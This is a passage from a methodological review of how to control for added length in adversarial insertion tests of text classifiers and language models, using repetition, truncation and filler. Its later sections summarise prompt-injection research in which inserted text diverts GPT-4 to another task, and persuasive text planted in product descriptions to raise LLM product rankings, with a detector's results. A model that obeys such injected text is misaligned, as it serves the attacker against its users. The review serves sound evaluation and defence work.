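Length made some difference. Verma and colleagues repeated seven insertions and give matched scores for six, all of which lowered F1 by 0.009 to 0.025 more when repeated. The three insertions they truncated lowered F1 by 0.006 to 0.008 less than the full versions did. A length effect would predict both results, but repeating a phrase also makes a text odd, which could itself lower F1.

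But cutting 18 of the 38 words in the full XMD text recovered only 0.007 of the 0.170 drop. If every inserted word contributed equally to the drop, the cut would have recovered about 0.08. Truncation also raised the original post's share of the combined text from 24% to 38%, so the drop should have shrunk noticeably if simple dilution had caused it.

The content of the remaining 20 words may cause nearly all the harm, or any 20 words may be enough to disrupt the classifier, with further words adding little. Truncation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the repeated insertions can help. If any 20 words were enough, repeated keywords should have been about as harmful as XMD's text. Instead, the drops at about 20 words range from 0.008 to 0.163.

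Treating one of the repeated insertions as the filler splits XMD's matched drop into a length effect and a content effect. With text keywords as the filler, the length effect is 0.008, or 5% of the drop, and the content effect is 0.726 − 0.571 = 0.155. With text and image keywords together, the length effect is 0.053, or 33%, and the content effect is 0.110. The two fillers average about 22 and 23 words, so the sixfold difference between the two length effects must come mainly from the keywords' content.

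Neither filler is neutral. Text keywords repeat words already in the post, so they may reinforce the correct label and hide some of the harm from added length. Words such as "earth" and "rock" may suggest a landscape photograph and push the classifier towards "not humanitarian", which would exaggerate that harm. A neutral filler could give an estimate outside the range of 5% to 33%.

Some of the best evidence about content comes from insertions that needed no matching. The two GPT-2 versions differ in length by only two words on average, and Verma and colleagues neither repeated nor cut them, but F1 is 0.684 with one and 0.628 with the other. Two extra words are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.056, since eight copies of the text keywords lowered F1 by 0.008.

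The three XMD versions also generated text of similar length before truncation. Adding the adversarial loss lowered F1 from 0.643 to 0.624, and adding text keywords lowered it further to 0.564, although the full version generated slightly less text than the version without text keywords. After truncation the gaps were almost the same, at 0.017 and 0.061, so adding the text keywords lowered F1 about three times as much as adding the adversarial loss. Since those keywords did little harm on their own, even in eight copies, the harm probably comes from combining them with image keywords or from the sentences that the generator writes around them.

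The scores support Verma and colleagues' conclusion that length is not the only cause of the drop in performance. They also write that the trends from their main experiments persist after matching. This is true of XMD but less so of the contrast between rules and language models. Before matching, F1 was 0.022 higher with text and image keywords than with GPT-2's text. After four repetitions, it was 0.003 lower. Part of GPT-2's apparent advantage over this simple rule was therefore due to length or to the lack of repetition.

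Two of the mechanisms by which length can change a prediction matter less here. The input limit cannot explain the drops, because even the longest condition averages only about 52 words. That is far below the 512 tokens that DistilBERT accepts, so the classifier received each post whole. Unusual length was evidently not enough to make this classifier fail either, though it is a more plausible problem. Original posts have a standard deviation of about 4 words, so an extra 20 words puts a typical post five standard deviations above the mean. But this applies to nearly all the matched insertions, and eight copies of the text keywords caused almost no drop.

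### Gaps in the control

Verma and colleagues report scores for length-matched insertions only on the disaster posts. On the Reddit posts, where the insertions kept their original lengths, XMD lowered F1 from 0.793 to 0.614, and the keywords and web links lowered it by at most 0.020. The image was also much more informative on the Reddit posts, so the disaster results may not carry over to them.

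The matched scores have no error bars, which matters most for the smallest changes. Suppose the classifier finds six of the nine posts about affected individuals and wrongly gives that label to three others. If it misses one more of the nine, F1 for that label falls from 0.67 to 0.59 and macro-F1 falls by about 0.016, more than twice the 0.007 that XMD's score regained after truncation. The gap of 0.155 between XMD's text and the repeated text keywords is much harder to attribute to a few posts.

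The table of matched scores has one blank cell. The appendix gives no F1 for two copies of the text from the post with the most similar image, though they would average 23 words, close to the target. The omission is unfortunate because that insertion is ordinary human writing and was the most harmful of the rule-based ones.

The matching is approximate. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of copies gives 16 words for image keywords, 17 to 18 for captions, 22 for text keywords and 23 for text and image keywords. The lengths also vary from post to post. Image keywords have a standard deviation of 2 words, or 10 after five copies, so some posts received only a handful of extra words and others nearly 30.

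Word count is also a poor measure of the length of web links. Five links count as five words if a researcher splits the text at spaces, but at a dozen tokens each they add 60 tokens, probably more than twice as many as 20 ordinary words. Links were also unfamiliar to the classifier, because Verma and colleagues had removed them from the text before training. The drop of 0.041 for repeated links could therefore reflect their token count or their unfamiliarity, so it is not a good estimate of the effect of adding 20 words.

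Verma and colleagues don't say which end of XMD's text they cut. In the California example, the words from the post come early in the insertion and "earth" and "rock" come near the end. If other insertions follow the same order, cutting the end would tend to remove the content from the image, and cutting the beginning would tend to remove the text keywords. The meaning of the small recovery after truncation would then depend on which end was cut. If it was the end, the recovery would suggest that the classifier fails even without most of the image content, the part that makes the insertion "cross-modal".

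The control also covers only one classifier, and better ones now exist. Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, report macro-F1 scores of up to 0.834 on the same 955 posts. GPT-4, given one worked example, scored 0.673, below the fused classifier of 2022. A classifier that makes better use of the image might be less sensitive to the length or content of added text.

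### What the human raters judged

Verma and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one, raters saw two versions of each of 200 disaster posts, one with XMD's text and one with text from the further-trained GPT-2, and chose the version more likely to be a real post. Most raters chose XMD's version for 78.5% of the posts and GPT-2's for 9.3%.

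The other survey used 100 posts, half of them with XMD's text added. Three people rated each post from 1 to 5 on whether it could be a real social media post. The original posts averaged 3.61 (± 0.53) and the altered ones 3.38 (± 0.39). A t-test gave a p-value of 0.24, meaning a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two kinds of post were equally realistic.

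Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the altered posts are realistic. But failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none, and the reported p-value is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The paper doesn't define the ± values, but if they are standard deviations across 50 posts of each kind, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.015, which most researchers would count as a significant difference.

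Neither survey asked people to label the posts, which is a bigger problem for an insertion test. An insertion can leave a post looking real but change the category it belongs in. For example, the slides for the study show the California post with an insertion from the further-trained GPT-2 saying that communities had "to distribute food due to the heavy rains". A careful person might now label the post "rescue, volunteering or donation effort". If the classifier did too, the test would count a reasonable answer as an error.

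Matching lengths cannot correct for this. If an insertion changes the correct label for some posts, the resulting drop is counted in the content effect even though the classifier made no mistake. Naik and colleagues had annotators check their altered sentences, and Liang and colleagues had students classify theirs. A similar check on XMD's text would show how much of the 0.163 drop comes from real mistakes. It would have to include the truncated versions, because the surveys covered only insertions of the original length.

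Members of the same group later tested much shorter insertions in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning* (Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar, 2023). They added words describing objects in a picture, so that "girl on a chair" became "little girl on a wooden chair". One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. Adding an average of only 1.27 words lowered F1 from 0.791 to 0.625. That 0.166 drop is about as large as the drop from XMD's 38 words, though the model and task were different.

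Length is an unlikely cause because so few words were added. But a single adjective can change the correct answer in this task. If a picture shows a chair but not what it is made of, "a girl on a chair" follows from the picture and "a girl on a wooden chair" does not. The added words had to resemble attributes that software had detected in the picture, which makes such changes less likely but still possible. Ramshetty and colleagues again asked people to rate quality, using captions from a different dataset. The altered captions scored 4.07 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for the originals.

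## Matching by repetition, and what repetition adds

Repetition is the simplest way to make a short insertion as long as a long one, because it needs no new wording. But it changes more than length, and the other changes depend on which text is repeated. Verma and colleagues repeated the inserted text, while other researchers have repeated a neutral phrase or the original text.

### Three designs

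Suppose a 20-word adversarial insertion makes the classifier miss the damage report in the post about the bridge on Mill Road. To test whether the added length caused the miss, a researcher could instead add about 20 words by inserting "sky looked lovely" seven times, "noted" 20 times, or two or three more copies of the post.

| Text repeated | What stays the same | What changes besides length | Question answered |
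|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | The original text and the vocabulary of the insertion | The amount of the insertion's content | Would a short insertion do as much harm as a long one if it had as many words? |
| Neutral phrase | The original text and the evidence for each label | Little, if the phrase is truly neutral | Does extra text do harm when it gives no evidence? |
| Original text | The information in the text | The number of times the evidence appears | Does a longer text cause errors when nothing dilutes the evidence? |

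All three designs also make the text repetitive, which can itself affect a classifier. Only the neutral phrase measures the length effect as defined so far, which is the effect of adding filler that favours no label.

### How to match lengths by copying

1. Choose the unit. Words are easier to count, but tokens are what the classifier processes and what count towards its input limit. If the unit is tokens, count them with the classifier's own software.
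2. Set the target length. This should be the length of the insertion under comparison, preferably for each text separately and not as an average.
3. Divide the target by the length of one copy and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Choose one rule for the remainder and apply it to every text. Either use whole copies and accept a small mismatch, or cut the last copy to reach the target exactly.
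5. Put the copies where the comparison insertion goes, and keep the paragraph breaks of the original text.
6. Count the length again in the text that the classifier actually receives, and report the average and the spread.

For "sky looked lovely" and a target of 20 words, 20/3 = 6.67, which rounds to seven copies, or 21 words. Six copies followed by "sky looked" would give exactly 20, but the text would end in a fragment and contain "lovely" one fewer time than the other two words. The extra word hardly matters here, because the eight words about the bridge make up 28% of the text with seven copies and 29% with a 20-word insertion.

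Counting tokens can give a different answer. Suppose the software splits "lovely" into two tokens and the researcher ends each copy with a full stop, so each copy has five tokens. If the 20-word insertion has 24 tokens, the nearest match is five copies, with 25 tokens, while seven copies would have 35.

Repeating a text a whole number of times can miss the target length by up to half a copy. The mismatch is at most 1.5 words for a three-word phrase but can reach six words for a 12-word sentence, so repetition suits short phrases best. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, copied whole paragraphs and accepted any text within 70 tokens of its target length.

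Verma and colleagues used the same number of copies for every post within a method, which is why their matched lengths varied so much. Choosing the number separately for each post would equalize the lengths, but the amount of repetition would then vary, with a one-word insertion appearing 20 times and a five-word insertion only four times.

### Repeating the inserted text

The main fault of this design is that each copy adds content as well as length. The simple classifier that averages token scores shows how much this can matter. Its example post has 12 tokens that score 0.5 each. Suppose someone adds a three-token phrase whose tokens score −0.5 each:

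- With one copy, the mean is (6 − 1.5)/15 = 0.30.
- With one copy and 18 neutral tokens, it is (6 − 1.5)/33 = 0.14.
- With seven copies, it is (6 − 10.5)/33 = −0.14.

Going from one copy to seven lowers the mean by 0.44. Length accounts for 0.16 of this and the extra content for 0.27, which don't sum to exactly 0.44 because of rounding. A researcher who tested only one copy and seven copies could not separate the two effects, and might attribute the whole fall to length.

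The same problem affects the 2022 scores. The extra harm from five copies of the image keywords could come from the roughly 13 additional words, or from four more mentions of keywords such as "earth" and "rock".

The fault matters less for Verma and colleagues' conclusion. Repeating the keywords made the inserted text longer and gave it more chances to mislead the classifier, but it still did far less harm than the generator's text. If the extra copies push towards a wrong label, they bias the test against the researcher's claim, so a remaining gap is good evidence for a content effect. Copies that support the right label, as the text keywords may, bias the test in favour of the claim.

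It is tempting to correct for the extra content by assuming that seven copies have seven times the effect of one. Attention doesn't work that way. In the earlier attention example, the post's 12 tokens together contribute 20.1 + 11 = 31.1 to the sum that softmax divides by. If the inserted phrase also has one token with a logit 3 higher than the rest, each copy contributes 22.1, and the share of attention that goes to k copies is

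22.1k / (22.1k + 31.1)

The share is 0.42 for one copy, 0.83 for seven and 0.91 for fourteen. The first six extra copies raise it by about 0.42, and the next seven raise it by only 0.08.

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. It covers language models given a question followed by N copies of the same assertion about the answer. As N grows, the model's output approaches a limit that depends on the question. If the limit lies on the side of the original answer, no number of copies will change that answer permanently. In the paper's examples, some answers flipped almost immediately, some only after many copies, and some never.

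The proof assumes an unlimited context and a model in which each token draws only on earlier ones, so it doesn't cover BERT-style classifiers, where each token draws on those before and after it. But it is still a reason to expect that the same number of copies will have a strong effect for one text and a weak effect for another.

More copies can even weaken an effect. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times, started a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and measured the probability that the model would continue with the repeated word. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, this probability averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. In ModernBERT-base, a recent relative of BERT, it fell from 0.668 to 0.372 over the same range. When Wang measured each word separately, the probability dropped from its peak in all 13 models. When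 the word to be predicted came directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off in the three models Wang tested this way.

Wang concludes that exact repetition causes the later decline and that length does not. The evidence comes from replacing the 30 copies with alternatives, including random words of the same total length, which pushed the probability below 0.001. But those random words never included the target word, so the probability had little room to fall. A better test would keep three copies and add 27 other words. If the probability fell as much as it did with 30 copies, length or distance would be enough to explain the decline.

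These experiments concern the prediction of a single word, and a classifier may respond differently. To find out, a researcher can test one, two, four and eight copies of the inserted text, comparing each with a single copy padded to the same length with neutral filler. If performance differs between the repeated and padded versions, repetition has an effect beyond added length.

### Repeating a neutral phrase

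Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, avoided adding extra content by repeating a word with almost no content. They studied conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece and a language model replies after each message. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving mathematics problems. Models do worse in these conversations than when they get the whole task at once, and one possible reason is that their own earlier replies mislead them.

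To test this, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." They kept the user's messages and had the same model write its final answer again. This removed the content of the old replies but also made the conversation shorter. So in another condition they repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. A one-word filler can match any word count, and all 1,250 replacements that needed matching matched exactly.

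They compared the conditions on 264 conversations from five models, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged." once, against the original replies | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
| "Acknowledged." repeated to the original length, against the original replies | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |
| Repeated, against once | −0.001 | −0.039 to 0.035 |

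Restoring the conversation's length removed almost none of the models' gain, so the content of the old replies explains the improvement much better than length does. In the terms used for insertion tests, the length effect is about 0.001 with this filler and the content effect is 0.068.

The near-equality is imprecise, however, because the interval for the difference includes a loss of 0.039 from the longer filler, over half of the original gain. An average difference close to zero can also result from length effects that help on some tasks and hurt on others. The gain itself varied widely. With matched lengths, scores rose by 0.260 on tasks where the model calls software functions and by 0.140 on database queries, but fell by 0.022 on descriptions of data tables. Across a wider set of 2,973 conversations, a single "Acknowledged." raised scores by only 0.027 on average.

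Li and colleagues matched the filler to the reply by word count rather than token count. A line of code may have many tokens and few spaces, so the filler could still have been shorter than the reply in tokens, which are what the model processes. They also acknowledge that the repeated word forms a highly regular pattern. They claim only to have ruled out simple shortening as the explanation, which seems right.

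The models in these tests did not classify text. They wrote answers at the end of long exchanges, where the old replies may have contained mistakes that the models built on. Added words also change a short post's length proportionally more, since 20 extra words would more than double the length of a 12-word post. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a text classifier would respond to added words, but the design is easy to apply to one. A researcher would run the classifier on the original text with the adversarial insertion, with one neutral word, and with enough copies of that word to match the insertion's length. The extra copies must go in the same place as the single one, unlike those in the tests by Naik and colleagues.

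### Repeating the original text

Copies of the original text seem to be the safest padding. They add no distracting material and should rarely change the correct label, and the evidence makes up the same share of the text at any length.

Levy and colleagues used this design in 2024 to study true-or-false questions. Each question depended on two facts, each embedded in its own paragraph. One paragraph might state that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, and the other that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The question would be whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Levy and colleagues alternated copies of the two paragraphs until the text had about 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. The shortest version had about 250 tokens, so the longest contained roughly a dozen copies of each paragraph.

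Accuracy fell with length for all five models tested. The researchers had expected no loss, because a model could find both facts anywhere in the text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with copied paragraphs than with irrelevant text, which suggests that both length and irrelevant content reduced accuracy.

This is fairly good evidence for a length effect that doesn't depend on dilution, though repetition could have caused some of the loss. Some of the loss may also be specific to models that write their answers freely. Across the study, longer inputs made models more likely to answer "false" and more likely to give no answer, which Levy and colleagues counted as an error. A classifier with a fixed list of labels always answers, but it could develop a similar bias towards one label.

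A later experiment found the opposite effect. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row and told them not to reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. The largest gains came on tasks the researchers had designed to show the benefit. In one, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21.33% to 97.33%.

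They also padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version, and accuracy did not improve. The gain therefore came from the content of the second copy. Their explanation is that in these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them before it has seen the question. Repeating the prompt puts a second copy of the options after the question. Consistent with this, gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came first. In BERT-style classifiers, tokens can already draw on the text on both sides, so repetition should not help in this way.

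The gain from repetition mostly disappears when models reason step by step. In that setting, Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition improved results in five of 28 comparisons, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B on five benchmarks. Repeating the question raised average accuracy by 3.09 points when the model had to answer directly, but by only 0.67 with default prompts. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), which tested questions about passages and general facts, repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt.

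These results are compatible with those of Levy and colleagues, because the two studies repeated different parts of the prompt. Levy and colleagues used up to a dozen copies of the evidence but asked the question once. Leviathan and colleagues repeated the whole prompt, including the question, and used at most three copies. A few copies of the whole prompt may help a model that answers directly, while many copies of the evidence do harm, but neither study tested both designs on the same questions.

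Repeating the original text therefore changes more than its length. Suppose a classifier built on a language model loses 3 points from added length and gains 3 points from processing the post a second time. Its score would stay the same, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that length has no effect.

### When repetition is evidence for a label

A classifier can also treat repetition itself as a sign of one label. This might be reasonable for a spam filter, since spam is often repetitive. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found a less reasonable case in a classifier that labels Russian texts as human-written or machine-written.

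Kirichenko copied every fourth sentence of 60 documents, which made them 25% longer, and also shortened the same documents by 24%. Several versions of the classifier, each trained with a different part of the data left out, then labelled the altered documents. Of 464 decisions, 109 changed after the copying, all to "human", and four changed after the shortening.

Kirichenko first took this as a sign that the classifier was sensitive to the amount of text, but withdrew that explanation because the two changes in length were almost the same size. The better explanation is M01, one of the classifier's 22 style features. Software scores how similar each sentence is to the next, and M01 is the standard deviation of those scores within a document.

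Two identical sentences have a similarity of 1.0, while neighbouring sentences in these documents usually score about 0.5. Copying every fourth sentence turns each group of four into five, so about one neighbouring pair in five is identical. If every other pair scored exactly 0.5, the standard deviation of the similarities (M01) would rise from 0 to 0.2. Its typical value in the training data was 0.0907 for human texts and 0.0746 for machine texts. In every version of the classifier, a higher M01 counted towards a human label, and the copying raised M01 far above what is normal for either label. The median rise was 7.86 times the standard deviation of M01 across all documents.

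The experiment still can't show how much length contributed, because length, repetition and layout changed together. The program that copied the sentences also rejoined the text with single spaces, which removed a median of 75.6% of the paragraph breaks. Lost paragraph breaks are unlikely to have caused the 109 changes, since the shortened documents lost more of them (83.5%). But shortening a text doesn't test the effect of lengthening it, so added length could still have caused some of the changes.

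Kirichenko planned a follow-up that would shorten documents without copying sentences or removing paragraph breaks. It failed one of the checks set in advance because M01, which should not have risen, rose slightly in the typical document. Kirichenko did not run the classifier on the shortened documents. A test of added length would need 25% more text with no repeated sentences and the paragraphs intact.

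Repeated sentences in the collection may be one reason the classifier linked M01 to human authors. A scan of the whole collection found that more than a tenth of the sentences were repeats in 17 of the 803 human documents. None of the 1,079 machine documents had any repeats. Kirichenko judged that ten of the 17 cases were errors from collecting the texts, such as blocks saved twice, and that four were genuine, including papers with a doubled bibliography. The other three remained unclear.

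Kirichenko attributes the link between M01 and human authorship to these repeats. They can explain only part of it, because 17 documents are about 2% of the human texts, too few to shift the median much. Human authors in this collection probably also varied more from one sentence to the next. Whatever the explanation, anyone who used copied sentences as a length control for this detector would have greatly overestimated the effect of length. Counting repeated sentences under each label in the training data is a quick first check, but it would not reveal a feature like M01, which can respond to repetition even if the training texts contain none.

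## Matching by truncation, and what truncation removes

Truncation matches lengths by shortening the long insertion instead of lengthening the short one. This avoids the odd repetition in text padded with copies. But truncation also removes content, and the effect depends on whether the researcher cuts the inserted text or the original.

### Cutting the insertion or fixing the total length

In one design, the researcher cuts the inserted text to a target length and leaves the original text whole, as Verma and colleagues did with their generator's output. In the other, the researcher keeps the input at its original length, so the inserted words displace original ones. The table applies both designs to the post about the bridge on Mill Road.

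| Design | Text the classifier receives | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Full insertion | The bridge on Mill Road collapsed this morning. My cousin took this photo from the hill, and the sky behind it looked lovely. | 23 |
| Insertion cut to eight words | The bridge on Mill Road collapsed this morning. My cousin took this photo from the hill. | 16 |
| Total fixed at eight words, half for each text | The bridge on Mill. My cousin took this. | 8 |

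Truncation removed the word "collapsed" from the last version. The remaining text doesn't mention damage, so "other" is now a reasonable answer, but a test that keeps the old label would count it as an error.

Fixing the total length rules out added length as the cause of a drop, but it dilutes the original text more than insertion without truncation does. If a researcher adds k words to a text of m words, the original makes up m/(m + k) of the result. If the k words replace original ones, the share is (m − k)/m, which is always smaller because (m − k)(m + k) = m² − k² is less than m². With six words inserted into a 12-word post, the original's share is 67% without truncation and 50% with it.

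The result also depends on which original words truncation removes. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested this on questions whose answer depended on a fact placed in a long text. Anthropic's model Opus had an accuracy of 0.95 to 1.00 with the whole text of about 32,000 tokens. When the text was cut to a quarter of that length, accuracy was 0.30 if the cut ignored content and 0.95 if it kept the evidence.

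A useful check is to run the classifier on the shortened original with nothing inserted. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), a student project on eight news articles, tested Grover, a network that labels news as human-written or machine-written. Ji and colleagues gave Grover only the first sentence of an article, then the first two, and so on. Grover labelled one machine-written article as human-written whenever it had fewer than five sentences. If they had instead replaced part of the article with human-written sentences to keep the total length fixed, they might have blamed the inserted sentences for the same error.

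### Bounded additions in essay scoring

*Calling Out Bluff* (Kumar, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of additions with and without a fixed total length. It tested five automatic essay-scoring systems on school essays with added material such as encyclopaedia sentences, song lyrics and false statements. "Unbounded" additions made the essay longer, while "bounded" additions kept it at its original length.

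Irrelevant additions should lower an essay's mark, and most people in a survey of 200 did lower it, so this was not an invariance test. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured the share of altered essays that got a higher mark than the original. For additions at the start, this share was on average 12% higher in the unbounded condition than in the bounded one. It was 7% higher for additions at the end, and there was no difference for additions in the middle.

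Kumar and colleagues conclude that the systems reward extra words at the start and end. But a bounded essay has also lost some of the student's own sentences, and the lower marks could reflect that loss. A system that only counted words would also respond the same way wherever they were added. If the additions displaced the sentences around them, the pattern might instead mean that the systems give more weight to openings and endings than to the middle.

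In their deletion tests, they removed sentences from the start, the end or random places, which reduced length and content together. Three of the five systems gave more than half of the essays a higher mark without their final sentences. Neither a preference for long essays nor a preference for complete ones predicts this result.

### Which part to keep

When a researcher cuts only the insertion, the choice of part can still decide the result. Suppose a classifier averages word scores. The eight words of the bridge post score 0.5 each, "sky" and "lovely" score −2 each, and every other inserted word scores 0:

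- With the full 15-word insertion, the mean is (4 − 4)/23 = 0.
- With its first eight words, the mean is 4/16 = 0.25.
- With its last eight words, the mean is (4 − 4)/16 = 0.

The two cuts leave texts of equal length, but one recovers half of the original mean of 0.5 and the other recovers none of it, because "sky" and "lovely" both come near the end.

The researcher must also decide whether to cut at a word or at the end of a sentence. Cutting at a word matches the target length exactly but can leave a fragment or change the meaning. Cut to seven words, "Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged except the footbridge" becomes "Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged". Someone therefore has to recheck the correct labels after the cut. Cutting at the end of a sentence avoids most of these problems but misses the target length. Kukreja and colleagues made their insertions of about 50 tokens this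 way, cutting longer paragraphs at the nearest sentence boundary.

*Beyond Truncation* (2026) proposes that a method for shortening language models' answers should have to retain more content than plain truncation of the same answer to exactly the same length. Methods that remove whole passages should also be compared with two simpler rules, deleting at random and deleting the longest sentences first. A researcher could likewise compare several ways of shortening an insertion to the same length.

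### The random-subsample check

Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, used random cuts to test whether a result depended on which part they kept. They studied brain activity, but the same check applies to text classification. They predicted two people's brain responses to photographs, using descriptions of the photographs and visual features computed by a neural network, and measured how much the visual features added to a prediction from the descriptions alone.

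The descriptions were either captions, averaging 10.4 words, or spoken narratives, averaging 41.3. To match the lengths, Nadolskis and colleagues cut each narrative to the length of its photograph's caption, keeping either the opening words or a stretch from the interior. In a separate analysis, they drew words at random from each narrative and kept them in their original order. The table gives the contribution of the visual features in brain regions that respond to places.

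| Part of the narrative kept | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Opening, about 10 words | 0.216 | 0.208 |
| Interior stretch, about 10 words | 0.237 | 0.227 |
| 10 random words | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| 20 random words | 0.145 | 0.144 |

All three ways of keeping about 10 words give values far above those for the full narrative. So the finding that visual features add more when descriptions are shorter doesn't depend on which part of the narrative is kept.

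The exact size of the effect depends on which words the cut keeps. The opening and interior cuts differ by about 0.02 in both people, which is more than the difference between one caption and a full narrative before matching (0.012 for one person and 0.015 for the other). If a researcher had kept only the opening words, the choice of cut could have produced an effect of that size.

Nadolskis and colleagues also tested whether the model that turned the descriptions into numbers needed long inputs. They gave it eight random 10-word samples of each narrative separately and averaged the results. This closed 78% of the gap between one sample and the full narrative for one person and 76% for the other. Eight samples cover about 89% of the words in a 41-word narrative, so regained content may explain most of the improvement. Averaging also reduces random variation, and the test doesn't separate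 the two effects.

To apply the check to a classifier, a researcher would make separate versions of each insertion from its opening, its ending and several random samples of its words, all cut to the same number of words. If performance varies little between these versions compared with the drop under study, the choice of cut is unimportant. Randomly sampled words form broken sentences, which may themselves confuse a classifier, so it is sensible to test random unbroken stretches too.

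### Optimising again after the cut

Many adversarial insertions come from a search that tries different wordings and keeps those that do the most harm. The search selects words that work together at a certain length, and a later cut can break up the combination. Let H(d) be the drop caused by an insertion d, and let H\*(k) be the largest drop that any insertion of k words could cause. Then

H(d cut to k words) ≤ H\*(k)

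A truncated insertion therefore gives only a lower bound on what a short insertion can do. If it is harmless, the original text's effect depended on the removed words, but another text of the same short length might still make the classifier fail. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the search with the shorter limit from the start, allowing as many attempts as for the long version.

Leite and colleagues avoided the problem because they applied their length limit during rewriting. They also compared persuasion techniques and found that changes in length didn't predict harm. The most damaging technique, obfuscation, made claims 0.39 tokens shorter on average.

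### Reading the result

If a drop survives truncation of the insertion, the removed words weren't necessary to cause it. As with XMD's text, though, truncation alone can't show that the content of the remaining words caused the drop. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) added office boilerplate to the evidence given to a decision model, and all of the text fit within the input limit. Accuracy was 79% with nothing added, 61% with 100 tokens of boilerplate, 52% with 300 and 52% with 800. Cutting 800 tokens to 300 would have left the whole 27-point drop in place, even though the boilerplate favoured no answer.

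Any truncation test can miss harm that levels off as the inserted text gets longer. Kukreja and colleagues tried irrelevant text of 1 to 300 tokens and found that the loss of support for the correct answer levelled off by about 50 tokens. A single cut from 300 tokens to 100 would have missed this length effect. Researchers should therefore test several lengths, including very short ones, and compare each with filler of the same length.

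A drop that disappears after truncation is harder to interpret, because the cut removed length and content together. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) studied inserted text that diverts a language model to a different task. The researchers kept only the first tokens of the data for that task. The attack on GPT-4 became more successful as they kept more tokens, then levelled off, and was effective above roughly 30. They attribute this to shorter pieces not giving the model enough information to do the inserted task, which is an effect of content, but the curve alone would fit a length effect just as well.

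Adding neutral filler to a truncated insertion can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Suppose F1 is 0.80 on the original texts, 0.60 with a 40-word insertion, and 0.76 with the insertion cut to 20 words. The researcher then adds 20 words of filler to restore the length. If F1 falls to 0.75, length accounts for 0.01 of the 0.16 that the cut recovered, and the content of the removed words accounts for 0.15. If F1 falls to 0.61, length accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

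### Length-controlled attacks on product rankings

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that rank products for a shopper's query. A seller can try to raise a product's rank by adding persuasive text to its description, and SCI-Defense is a classifier that detects such text. Length was a confound because the attacks made descriptions so much longer that length alone separated attacked descriptions from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked description scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

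In a revised version of the paper, Yu and colleagues added three variants with a fixed total length. Each variant had 480 attacks, one for each combination of 240 queries and two styles of persuasive text.

| Variant | Share of length for description and inserted text | Attacks that improved the product's rank | Products in the top three | AUROC of length alone | AUROC of SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
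| Uncut attack | no limit | not given | 0.506 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length of the original description | 50% and 50% | 0.275 | 0.185 | 0.468 | 0.821 |
| Length typical of the product category | 50% and 50% | 0.265 | 0.190 | 0.509 | 0.875 |
| Length typical of the category, insertion favoured | 10% and 90% | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.509 | 0.956 |

The cut attacks were much weaker, but they still improved the rank in about a quarter of cases. In another experiment in the paper, 7.1% of the target products were in the top three without any attack. If that figure also holds here, the uncut attack raised the top-three share by about 44 percentage points and the cut versions raised it by 10 to 12.

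The lost success is ambiguous for the reason already given, and also because the description lost much of its text. The insertion improved the rank in 122 cases when it took up 90% of the space and in 127 when it took up 50%, a difference well within chance. The extra inserted words may have been unnecessary, or their benefit may have cancelled the harm from losing most of the description. Yu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing a version that filled the insertion's share with neutral text. That version would also show how often shortening the description improves a product's rank by itself.

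The success rates probably understate what short insertions can achieve. Yu and colleagues produced the uncut texts by searching for up to five rounds against the ranking model, then cut the finished texts instead of searching again at the shorter length. In the example they print, the explicit recommendation comes at the end, so a cut that kept the opening would have removed it.

Once lengths matched, length alone did no better than guessing, while the detector, SCI-Defense, still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96. It must therefore respond to content, and it did best on the variant that kept the most inserted text. However, its fixed threshold was too high for the shorter attacks. SCI-Defense flagged 90% and 96% of the two styles of uncut attack but only 6.5% to 17.7% of the cut ones, most of which scored higher than honest descriptions but below the threshold.

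## Neutral filler, random text and other ways to hold length fixed

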